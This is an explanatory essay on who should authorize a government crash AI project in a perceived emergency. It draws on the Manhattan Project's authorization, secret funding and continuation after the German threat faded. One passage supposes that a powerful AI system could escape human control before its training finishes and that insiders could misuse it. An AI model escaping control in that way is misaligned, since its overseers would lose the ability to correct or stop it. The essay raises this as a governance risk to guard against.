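# Who should authorize a crash AI project during a perceived emergency

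## What has to be authorized, and by whom

A crash AI project would be a government's attempt to build the most capable AI it can, as fast as it can and at least partly in secret, because its leaders believe they face an emergency. They might believe that a rival state is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, or that AI systems are slipping out of human control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War.

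Who may order a crash AI project, and who may refuse, is partly a question of law and partly one of political philosophy. Answering it requires some terms from both fields.

### The terms

"Crash" comes from the crash dive, in which a submarine's crew skips or compresses normal procedures to submerge quickly. By 1940 the US Army Signal Corps laboratories were building eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis, outside the normal purchasing rules. The managers of a crash project gain speed in the same way, by running steps in parallel, overriding ordinary procedure and accepting waste or risk. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and by November 1942 they had decided to skip the pilot phase and go straight from research to full-scale production (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable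 uncertainty*). Scientists knew of seven ways to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs, and the project ended up using three. Lenfle also cites the economist Richard Nelson, who argued in 1959 that parallel development makes sense when nobody knows enough to pick one approach and there is no time to try them in turn. If time is not pressing, Nelson argued, it is better to do more background research first. The case for a crash project therefore depends on whether time really is short.

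A perceived emergency is a situation that decision-makers believe calls for immediate action, whether or not they are right. The encryption scare of late 2026 is a recent example. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion in the days before the statement. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged organizations to replace their encryption faster, starting at once, because of what AI companies had told it in private. The same day, it joined two other government offices in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious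 the danger was, and they could not check for themselves because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The alarm may be entirely sound, but nearly everyone outside a small circle has to take it on trust.

Authorization is a decision, by someone with the recognized power to make it, that lets a project start, grow, continue or use its product. For example, only the president may order a nuclear launch in the United States, as Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. A general who got hold of the codes and fired a missile would have launched it without having the power to authorize the launch.

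Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences (following Bovens, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). A minister who must answer to parliament and may have to resign is accountable, while one who publishes every document but whom nobody can question or punish is only transparent. For Bovens, the consequences can include a veto, but accountability is inherently retrospective because people answer for what they have already done. This is a limitation when the harm might be irreversible. He also notes that the body that finds a fault often can't act on it. For example, auditors expose waste, but parliament then has to put pressure on the minister.

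A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it, which takes more than legality. If a minister used a wartime statute still in force decades later to seize a company over an unrelated quarrel, the seizure might be legal, but people would have little reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also describes a descriptive sense of the word, traced to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority. This sense is not much help with a secret project, because people have no beliefs about a decision they have never heard of and can only trust or distrust the government in general.

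Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy depends on how a decision is made or on how good it is. In an influential account, Joseph Raz argues that an authority is justified if people who follow its orders do better, by the reasons they already have, than they would by judging for themselves. Emergency governments can make a strong claim to authority on this basis, because officials with secret intelligence may well know better than the public what the public has reason to do. But the claim fails if the intelligence is wrong, and the people expected to defer can't check whether it is.

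Finally, a check is any power to delay, expose, change or stop a decision, provided the decision-maker doesn't control that power. A court's power to freeze a seizure order is a check. A safety adviser whom the president can dismiss at will provides little check unless the adviser resigns and speaks publicly.

### Five decisions that can fall to different people

"Authorizing the project" sounds like a single act. There are at least five decisions in it:

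- declaring the emergency, which means judging that a report about a rival, or a test result from a laboratory, is alarming enough to set ordinary procedure aside;
- starting the work and paying for it, which may themselves come apart, since legislators can vote money without knowing what it will buy;
- taking over private laboratories or computing capacity;
- using the result, or releasing it to others;
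- stopping.

Approving one of these does not mean approving the next. Someone might reasonably support building a system in case a rival builds one, but oppose using it if the rival turns out not to have one.

The takeover raises the most obvious legal difficulty. In the United States, the most likely instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reads it as possibly allowing the president to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government took enough computing capacity this way, it could prevent anyone else from training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) without nationalizing any company. She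 adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to legally absorb private developers and who should lead a national project among the questions that still need research.

Seizing an AI laboratory is also a separate act from seizing the computers it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that nationalized OpenAI would get its researchers, models and rental contracts. If it seized the machines instead, it would affect many bystanders, because roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving its products, which now have around a billion users.

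The decision to stop is the easiest to overlook, because a project continues unless somebody decides to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that work should stop at set checkpoints unless the project's staff make a positive case that the next stage is safe and receive approval to continue. She would also let technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger an emergency pause, on the grounds that the people working directly with a model will be the first to see that something is wrong.

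### The candidates

The people and bodies who might make these decisions differ in how fast they can act, what they know, what mandate they have to decide for others, and whether anyone can hold them accountable for the result.

Hamilton made the classic case for giving this power to the head of government in *Federalist 70*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American presidency. He argued that one person acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that these qualities diminish as more people share power. He also argued that a single executive is easier to hold to account, since the public knows whom to blame. In a secret project, however, secrecy undermines that accountability, because public opinion cannot restrain a decision the public does not know about. An elected leader has a mandate but usually little technical knowledge, and depends on what advisers tell them.

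A cabinet or small committee decides somewhat more slowly than a single leader, but it has more knowledge to draw on, and a member may object. Its mandate comes mostly from its head. Hamilton's complaint that sharing power makes it hard to assign blame applies fully, and if the leader picks the members, they may never object.

A legislature has a broad electoral mandate and, in most democracies, controls public spending. But it is slow, few of its members understand the technology, and secrets are hard to keep among several hundred people. Governments often respond by briefing only a handful of members, who then cannot discuss the programme with the colleagues whose votes they would need to stop it.

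Courts are independent of the project and can bind the executive, but they usually can't act until someone brings a case, and that person must first find out that there is something to sue over. Judges have no electoral mandate and usually no technical knowledge. Published reasons and appeals hold them accountable, but secrecy weakens both.

An expert regulator can have the knowledge and act quickly within its remit. Its mandate comes from the statute that created it, and it answers to the legislature or to a minister who may be impatient to proceed. It also needs information from the companies it regulates.

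The companies are fast and know the most, but they lack a mandate and answer mainly to boards, investors and customers. Gibbons compares their chief executives to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because each can decide alone to release models that might eventually contribute to large-scale harm. After the 2023 boardroom conflict at OpenAI, Leader (2023) argued in *Charting a New Course* that elected governments should lead the development of AGI themselves, rather than only regulate it. That would provide a mandate only within one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same objection to national projects as to corporate ones, since past a certain stage a single country would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity.

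That paper favors a partnership of allies under American leadership, because several democratically accountable governments have a better claim to decide than one. The partners would move more slowly than a single government, and it would probably be less clear who answers for what. A wider international body would have the broadest mandate, but it might well include the feared rival. That would make it close to useless for authorizing a race, though perhaps the only candidate that could authorize a joint halt.

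How much slowness matters depends on the decision. An order to halt a dangerous training run may have to come within hours. Data centres take months or years to build, so three weeks of legislative debate over funding would not necessarily put a project behind its rivals.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

Leaders can go wrong by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act in a real emergency. If they act on a false alarm, the country may waste money, cut corners on safety, provoke the race it feared and leave its government with powers that outlast the scare. If they miss a real emergency, the country may be at the mercy of a rival or of an AI system that nobody can control.

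The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) says that fears of an adversary about to gain technological superiority are common, but it also calls for vigilance against real threats. The best-known mistake is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed only a handful. President Eisenhower had secret aerial photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he did not share them with the public.

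A false alarm is harder to discover than a missed emergency. People find out about a missed emergency when the rival's weapon appears, but a false alarm can go unnoticed for years, largely because of secrecy. The outside experts who could refute the evidence never see it, and most of the people who do see it work for the project or for the agency that raised the alarm. If the danger never arrives, the project's leaders can claim that their speed averted it, and nobody without access to the files can test that claim.

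Leaders can be right to act without proof, on a modest probability, if the feared outcome is bad enough. Their decision can be reasonable at the time even if the alarm later proves false. This is a good defence of the American scientists who feared a Nazi bomb, but it applies to the decision to start, and it gets weaker as better evidence comes in.

Even when an alarm is true, a crash project can be the wrong response. This is clearest when the worry is that AI is getting out of control, since a faster programme with fewer safeguards could make that happen. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that even when the worry is a rival, a project's leaders should stay open to the possibility that racing is not a workable way to protect the country.

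### How AI differs from a weapon

In a weapons project, the state is normally the customer and controls the finished product. With frontier AI, it would start from a much weaker position. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the private share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

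Private companies also have the expertise and much of the evidence. In the encryption scare, companies found the weaknesses and then told the government. The people best placed to warn a president of an emergency may therefore work for firms that could gain a great deal from a crash project, or lose everything in one. Their warnings could still be accurate, but a government without its own experts and computers would struggle to tell, as would any body meant to check the government.

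Unlike a bomb, AGI could help draft regulations, sift tax records and watch a population. Officials who can refuse or leak an order are among the checks on any government, and a leader with sufficiently capable AI might need fewer of them. Whoever authorizes the project as a defence measure may therefore also be authorizing a change in how the country is governed. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the crises that a project should plan for, alongside theft of the model and military threats from abroad.

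Building and using are also harder to separate for AI than for a bomb. A finished bomb can be stored until someone orders its use, but developers use a new model inside the laboratory, for instance on further AI research, before anyone decides to release it. At that stage insiders could misuse it and spies could steal it, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough system might escape human control before its training is complete. If a body's approval is required only for release, that approval could come too late.

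Even when a law names the official responsible for a crash project, past or future, one still has to ask who actually decided, on what evidence, who else knew at the time, and who could have stopped it.

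## How Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project, 1939 to 1944

Historians date President Franklin Roosevelt's approval of the atomic bomb to at least three moments. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) dates it to 9 October 1941, when he told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's weapons research, to go ahead. The Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush* gives 19 January 1942, the date of a handwritten note. The official history, *The New World, 1939/1946* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), treats a report of December 1942 as the commitment to produce a bomb. The dates differ because Roosevelt approved the project one step at a time rather than in a single decision. The cost grew rapidly, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for.

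### A letter, a committee and $6,000

In early October 1939, a month after war began in Europe, Roosevelt received a dossier that included a letter signed by Albert Einstein. According to a history from the National Academies, the dossier described the enormous energy released by splitting uranium and warned, based on information from Berlin, that German scientists would very likely organize a massive effort to build a weapon that used it. At this point, the idea of a German bomb project was an inference about what capable people would probably do.

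Roosevelt's first response was small. A Uranium Committee of three officials met on 21 October with several outside scientists, including the Hungarian-born physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, records that the committee's report of 1 November named a bomb as one possibility. The committee also recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history.

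Bush took over the committee in 1940 and had it report directly to him. He dropped its two military members and, for security reasons, appointed no foreign-born scientists, according to the encyclopedia entry *S 1 Executive Committee*. This excluded several of the people who had raised the alarm. Publication of uranium research also stopped.

On 28 June 1941, while the country was still at peace, Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as its director. He did so through *Executive Order 8807* (1941), citing the "unlimited national emergency" he had declared a month earlier. The order let the director support research on "the mechanisms and devices of warfare" and sign contracts within whatever funds Congress appropriated or the president allocated. It doesn't mention uranium. *The Manhattan Project* notes that Bush had lobbied hard for the new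 office. His position was now much stronger because he answered only to the president and could use the prestige of the White House against other agencies.

### Three men in October 1941

The push for a bomb came from Britain, where a government committee code-named MAUD had reported favourably on building one. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, before an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had finished checking them. Vice President Henry Wallace was the only other person at the meeting. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush went over the likely cost and duration and stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt wanted the work to move quickly, but for the time being he limited it to research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, then get Roosevelt's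 permission before starting production. Roosevelt added that he could find a way to pay for it.

Roosevelt thus separated investigating from producing, and kept the decision to produce for himself. That was about as cautious as a three-man meeting could be. But he also decided who would advise him. On his instructions, Bush removed uranium work from the National Defense Research Committee, which included civilian scientists and officers from both services, and a much smaller Top Policy Group took over broad policy. Its members were Bush, his colleague James Conant (the president of Harvard), Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. The Department of Energy counts Roosevelt as a sixth member, which would make him and Wallace the only elected members.

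The instructions of 9 October seem to have been oral. The written record is thin for the whole period, and Smyth warned that documents often did not mention plutonium, or even the bomb, for security reasons.

Compton's committee reported on 6 November. It estimated that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, would make a powerful weapon, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. The range for the quantity was wide, but the committee agreed with the British that a bomb was feasible. Bush forwarded the findings on 27 November. Ten days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and on 16 December Wallace, Stimson and Bush met to approve the new organization. Wallace also invited the budget director, Harold Smith, to discuss funding.

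Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, when he wrote to Bush, "OK" and "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". The expansion had begun before this written approval. Bush had already appointed the programme's chiefs, and one of them, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, had received $400,000. Roosevelt also returned the reports for Bush to keep, so Bush held the main evidence of what the president had agreed to.

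### What they knew about Germany

In March Bush sent Roosevelt a progress report. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) reports that the explosive now looked more powerful, the amount needed smaller, and production more certain. Bush wrote that there might be a race with Germany, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps toward finding out. He proposed to hand the whole matter to the War Department once production plants were under way that summer.

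Roosevelt answered two days later. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), he wrote that the work should be pushed with due regard to time, which was "very much of the essence". He had no objection to handing it to the Army, and his only condition was that Bush be certain of "absolute secrecy". He did not ask Bush to find out what the Germans were doing.

The case for a crash project depends on time being short, yet Roosevelt pressed for speed two days after learning that his adviser had no information on the German program. This was not necessarily a mistake. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, losing would have been terrible, and the project did not yet cost much. The contracts Bush listed for Roosevelt add up to about $2.6 million. Oddly, nobody seems to have tried to get better information about the German program at the same time, though that would surely have cost less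 than building a factory.

Roosevelt next approved the Army's takeover of the project on June 17, 1942, four days after Bush sent a report. Four production methods were still competing at the time. The Army offered better security, and its Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. In September the Army chose Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had been overseeing its construction work, to run the project. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), Groves recalled that the whole project was expected to cost less than $100 million.

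On 23 September a conference that included Stimson, Marshall, Bush and Conant put a Military Policy Committee in charge of developing and manufacturing the bomb, and of planning its use. Bush was chairman, with Conant as his alternate. The other members were Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves, who ran the project. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943), written in June, describes the same arrangement, with Groves supervising the work under the general direction of Bush's committee. Groves therefore sat on the committee that directed him, and Bush, its chairman, had done the most to promote the project. No member had the task of arguing against the project, though they may well have been the best people for the job.

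### The commitment of December 1942

The committee's first major document was the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush signed on 15 December. It is the closest thing to a full case for building the bomb.

The evidence that a bomb was feasible had become strong. Earlier that month an experimental pile of uranium and graphite had sustained a chain reaction. Competent physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. A panel of industrial engineers had reviewed the manufacturing plans and recommended going straight to a full-scale diffusion plant. But the estimated size of an efficient bomb had risen from 5–10 kilograms of material to about 25, which meant larger factories, and nobody yet knew which production method would work best. The committee wanted to pursue three methods, at a total cost of about $400 million,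 with a "good chance" of producing bombs in the first half of 1945.

The committee had a few facts about Germany. German scientists had started work in 1939, and after Germany conquered Norway they had increased production at a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for one route to a bomb. The committee judged from these facts that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, although it was highly improbable that Germany could use a bomb in 1943. It added that almost no real information was available and that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Bush told Roosevelt in his covering letter that they did not know where they stood in the race, and that Germany might well produce bombs first.

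In the fourteen months after the October meeting, the scientists had learned a great deal about whether a bomb would work but very little about whether anyone else was building one. The cost had grown to at least four times Compton's figure, which covered only separating the uranium.

The committee also had a reason to continue that did not depend on Germany. It wrote that even if the war seemed likely to end before a bomb was ready, one would still have to ask whether to pursue the pile route, because it might yield atomic power as well as explosive, and the United States had to be among the nations that had both. A reader who supported the project only as a defence against Hitler might have questioned this reasoning. It matters more in the next stage, when the German threat collapsed.

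Another passage concerns danger to people who had no say. The pile process carried a very slight chance of an accident involving "complete destruction of life within a large area". The committee wanted the pile in an isolated place and wanted the government to promise to cover contractors against any loss, injury or lawsuit. Both precautions were sensible, but the second also committed the public to an open-ended liability that even Bush couldn't estimate.

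Wallace, Stimson and Marshall initialled the recommendations as approved, and the papers went to Roosevelt. He agreed, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2011). As far as these documents show, no one outside the executive branch had needed to approve anything up to this point.

### Hiding the money

Research had been cheap enough to pay for from general funds, but $400 million was too much. By December 1942 the Army had made $85 million available from construction money controlled by the Chief of Engineers. The Military Policy Committee recommended letting him sign contracts for more than he had and pay for them from any money under his control. Under this plan, the President would later ask Congress for at least $315 million to top up those funds.

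Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend a funding request before an appropriations committee. He wanted Congress to vote the money for the president to spend at his discretion. Wellerstein points out that this secrecy meant withholding information from members of Congress, who Bush feared would leak it. Citing other correspondence, Wellerstein adds that Bush also feared any appropriations committee would think the bomb was science fiction.

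The best account of how the project was funded is the *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote to Stimson. He explained that the money had come from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from a War Department budget line called "Expediting Production", which he supervised. When the department asked for more, he and Marshall told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, off the record in closed sessions, that the project was the reason the sums were so large, but they mentioned it only "in a general way".

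No continuous set of annual accounts appears among these documents, but the sums that officials mentioned along the way show how the commitment grew.

| Date | Sum | What it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First government outlay | *The Manhattan Project* |
| November 1941 | $50–100 million | Estimated cost of separating the uranium | Department of Energy |
| March 1942 | $2.6 million | Total of the contracts listed for Roosevelt | Bush |
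| September 1942 | Under $100 million | Expected cost of the whole project | Isegoria |
| December 1942 | $85 million | Made available so far | Military Policy Committee |
| December 1942 | $400 million | Expected cost of the whole project | Military Policy Committee |
| 1944 | $800 million | Hidden in that year's military spending bill | Statecraft |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Spent so far, as told to a House subcommittee | Patterson |
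| End of the war | $2.2 billion | Total spent | *The Manhattan Project* |

Wellerstein puts the final cost at around $2 billion, five times the estimate that Roosevelt approved in December 1942. If the last two rows of the table counted the same spending, the project would have spent a billion dollars in about six months, so they probably count different things. Even with the papers in front of him, a congressman would probably have struggled to find out what the project had cost by a given date.

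### What Congress knew

The first serious inquiry came from a Senate committee on waste in war spending, chaired by Harry Truman. In 1943 it decided to visit the project's site at Pasco, in Washington state. The War Department refused, and Stimson dealt with the committee in person and by letter. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the journalist Catie Edmondson, who investigated the episode for the *New York Times*, sums up his message as "Trust us on this one, Harry". Truman found out roughly what the project was for and, according to Wellerstein, told a constituent, but he was in no position to question Stimson about it in a hearing. He received a proper briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

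By 1944 the administration worried that the work was going too slowly, and it could no longer fund the project just by diverting money from other purposes. It needed about $800 million. Stimson and Bush went to the leaders of the House and brought Marshall because of his enormous reputation. A few senators attended a separate meeting afterward. One got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before. The officials asked the leaders to provide the money, hide it, and discourage questions. Speaker Sam Rayburn told other members to trust him.

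The money for the bomb project went into the military spending bill under "expediting production", with a vague paragraph in the committee's report about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found that no one questioned it. Only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew what the money was for.

The project barely stayed secret. Rayburn once saw one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter, and the congressman looked guilty. He had told the reporter about the $800 million. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

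The most persistent objector was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations who often turned up at military sites to look for waste. Early in 1944 he demanded to see the project, and Patterson talked him out of it. He tried again a year later. Patterson had just asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had directed it and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer several other questions. The members raised no objection, but Engel was furious when he heard about it.

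On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. According to Patterson's account, he told them that distinguished scientists backed the project, that very capable companies were doing the work, and that he did not know what the project was. If that was true, Patterson, who was in charge of one of the project's two funds, knew no more about its purpose than the congressmen did. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

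Engel had some leverage, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested a compromise in which Engel would see a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this, expecting it to satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that the leaders pick two discreet senators and two discreet congressmen to visit the main plants. In a 1965 interview, preserved in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman who was threatening to expose the project away from Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site.

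Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt approved the trip but died before it took place, and that Truman then approved it again. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson is somewhat suspicious of this story. No record of Engel's own impressions has turned up.

Engel threatened to complain publicly just before a vote, and got further than Truman's whole committee had. But from the outside he could only ask about waste. A breakdown of the cost of roads and housing could show whether the Army was overpaying for land, but it could not help anyone judge whether to build an atomic bomb.

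### Lawful delegation, or consent without knowledge

Roosevelt's legal position was fairly secure for the research stage, because his order creating OSRD covered research on weapons of any kind and the sums were small. His position grew stronger after Pearl Harbor, when Congress declared war and, on 18 December 1941, passed an act that let the president exempt agencies from many of the usual rules on contracts. Roosevelt extended those powers to OSRD in August 1942, in *Executive Order 9219* (1942).

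Contracting powers don't supply money, however. The Constitution allows spending only under appropriations made by law, and the law generally forbids officials to commit funds that Congress has not yet voted. The December 1942 plan to sign contracts first and find the money later came close to breaking that law, and may have broken it, depending on which wartime exceptions applied. The later spending looks legally safer, because Congress had voted money for "expediting production", which arguably covers a factory for making a new weapon, and wartime bills contained few detailed items. Edmondson knew of no precedent for anyone challenging such spending after the fact.

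A defender of the arrangement can therefore call this ordinary wartime delegation. Congress had given an elected commander-in-chief huge sums under broad headings because it could not supervise a world war item by item. Most members had no idea how any particular weapon worked. Their leaders knew about this one and vouched for it, and a member who accepts a leader's word is still making a choice. Through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress took over the project's products rather than disowning them.

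This defence overlooks the difference between delegating a decision and not knowing that there is one. Members who voted for the 1944 bill could tell that they were leaving details to the War Department, but not that one of those details was an atomic bomb, or that the same work might yield a source of energy which, in the Military Policy Committee's words, could "alter the trend of civilization". Rayburn and his colleagues had no power to appropriate money on behalf of the other 520 or so members. They were also not choosing freely, because they first heard of the bomb when the plants were already being built, and refusing would have meant abandoning them in the middle of a war. Congress gave its later approval after the war, when the country already had the bomb, so that approval is a poor guide to what Congress would have said in 1942.

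The defender is probably right that the project was legal, at least from 1944. But only the few leaders who were briefed consented to it, and they did so late. Keeping the bomb from Germany was an excellent reason to tell few people, and the indiscretions of Truman and of Rayburn's congressman show that Bush was right to worry about leaks. But it did not rule out briefing the same leaders in 1942, before the large contracts, when they could still have refused. Bush also feared that a committee would find the project too fanciful to fund. That was no reason for secrecy, because deciding whether to gamble public money on the project was the committee's job, and in December 1942 plenty of sensible people might have found it fanciful.

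## Why the bomb project continued after the German threat ended, 1944 to 1946

In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to building one. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the American project, but its managers did not slow down. They tested a bomb eight months later, and the United States dropped two on Japan within a month of the test.

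There were serious arguments for carrying on, since the war with Japan was still killing people on both sides. But nobody with the power to stop the project seems to have weighed them against the arguments for stopping.

### What the Alsos mission found

The investigators belonged to Alsos, an intelligence mission under General Groves's command. They moved with the Allied armies to learn how close Germany was to a bomb, and captured most of the key German scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that the Strasbourg papers were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research, in an account quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. By the time the fighting ended, the mission's concern had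 shifted to the Soviet Union. The Army source describes the team removing radium from a German town shortly afterward, the night before Soviet forces were due to occupy it.

The word "irrefutable" may partly reflect hindsight, and a cautious officer might have wanted papers from more than one city. Still, this evidence was far better than anything Bush had in 1942.

The news spread unevenly. Groves knew because he was in charge of the mission, and some scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, knew by the end of the year. But Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war. Several of the people who had pressed hardest for a bomb worked there, and they apparently spent about six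 months afraid of a threat their own government had good reason to discount. Nobody had told Albert Engel, the congressman who was demanding answers in February 1945, what the project was for, so he couldn't ask whether the reason for it still held.

No committee, not even the Military Policy Committee, was responsible for reconsidering whether to continue the project. The committee's leading civilians, Bush and Conant, were thinking instead about the post-war period, and in September 1944 they warned Stimson of an arms race and urged international inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the main documents, notes that historians trace this warning to Bush and Conant's worry that Roosevelt was too relaxed about keeping an Anglo-American monopoly.

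Meanwhile the project had acquired other purposes. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". In May Stimson called the bomb a possible "master card" in dealing with Moscow. The committee had argued in 1942 for continuing part of the work even if the war ended first.

The argument for racing Hitler to a bomb did not apply to Japan, which American leaders did not expect to build one. The argument for using the bomb project against Japan was that it might shorten the war. A project can legitimately continue for a new purpose, and this one could well have been good enough, but it needed its own decision. Someone who authorizes a crash AI project against one rival faces the same problem, because the people running it will probably find other uses for the result before anyone checks whether the rival is still a threat.

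### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. In Rotblat and Sherwin (1989), *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he said that fear of the Germans was "the only reason" he worked on the bomb. His doubts began with the size of the project. He reasoned that if the Americans needed so many people and so much money, Germany could hardly build a bomb in the middle of a war. His doubts grew in March 1944, when Groves remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, written some forty years later, Rotblat does not vouch for Groves's exact words but is sure of their meaning.

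When Rotblat heard that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the incriminating conversations in it were fabricated. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

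Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. He later gave an account of why others stayed:

- Most often, they were curious to see whether the theory would work, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait for the test.
- Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

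He thought that those with a social conscience were a minority of his colleagues, and that most were content to let others decide. This is one man's memory, and because he left, he had some reason to judge harshly those who stayed. But it fits what happened. A resignation can work as a check if it makes other people ask questions, but his did not because he was ordered to keep quiet.

### What Truman was told, and what he decided

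Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman, who as a senator had learned only roughly what the project was for, got his first full briefing from Stimson and Groves on 25 April. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein's annotated documents for his 2025 book of the same name. Groves brought 23 pages covering the science, the factories, security, foreign programmes, funding and the plan of operations. He later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves expected the first bomb to be ready around 1 August and did not think it needed a full-scale test. Stimson's three pages dealt with the larger dangers, including the possible destruction of modern civilization. The two men told Truman about the plan to use the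 bomb and the problems it might cause after the war, but neither asked him whether the project should continue.

Wellerstein argues that Truman never decided to drop the bomb in the usual sense. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, summarizes the argument as saying that the project went ahead without Truman's direction and that his main contribution was inaction. Truman intervened once, when he agreed at Stimson's urging to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. Wellerstein thinks Truman left those talks believing that Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". A sample announcement prepared for him named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

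Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. On 24 July, Stimson showed Truman a telegram that gave 6 August as the date for the first bomb "of tested type" and 24 August for the second. The telegram left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first bomb of the tested type.

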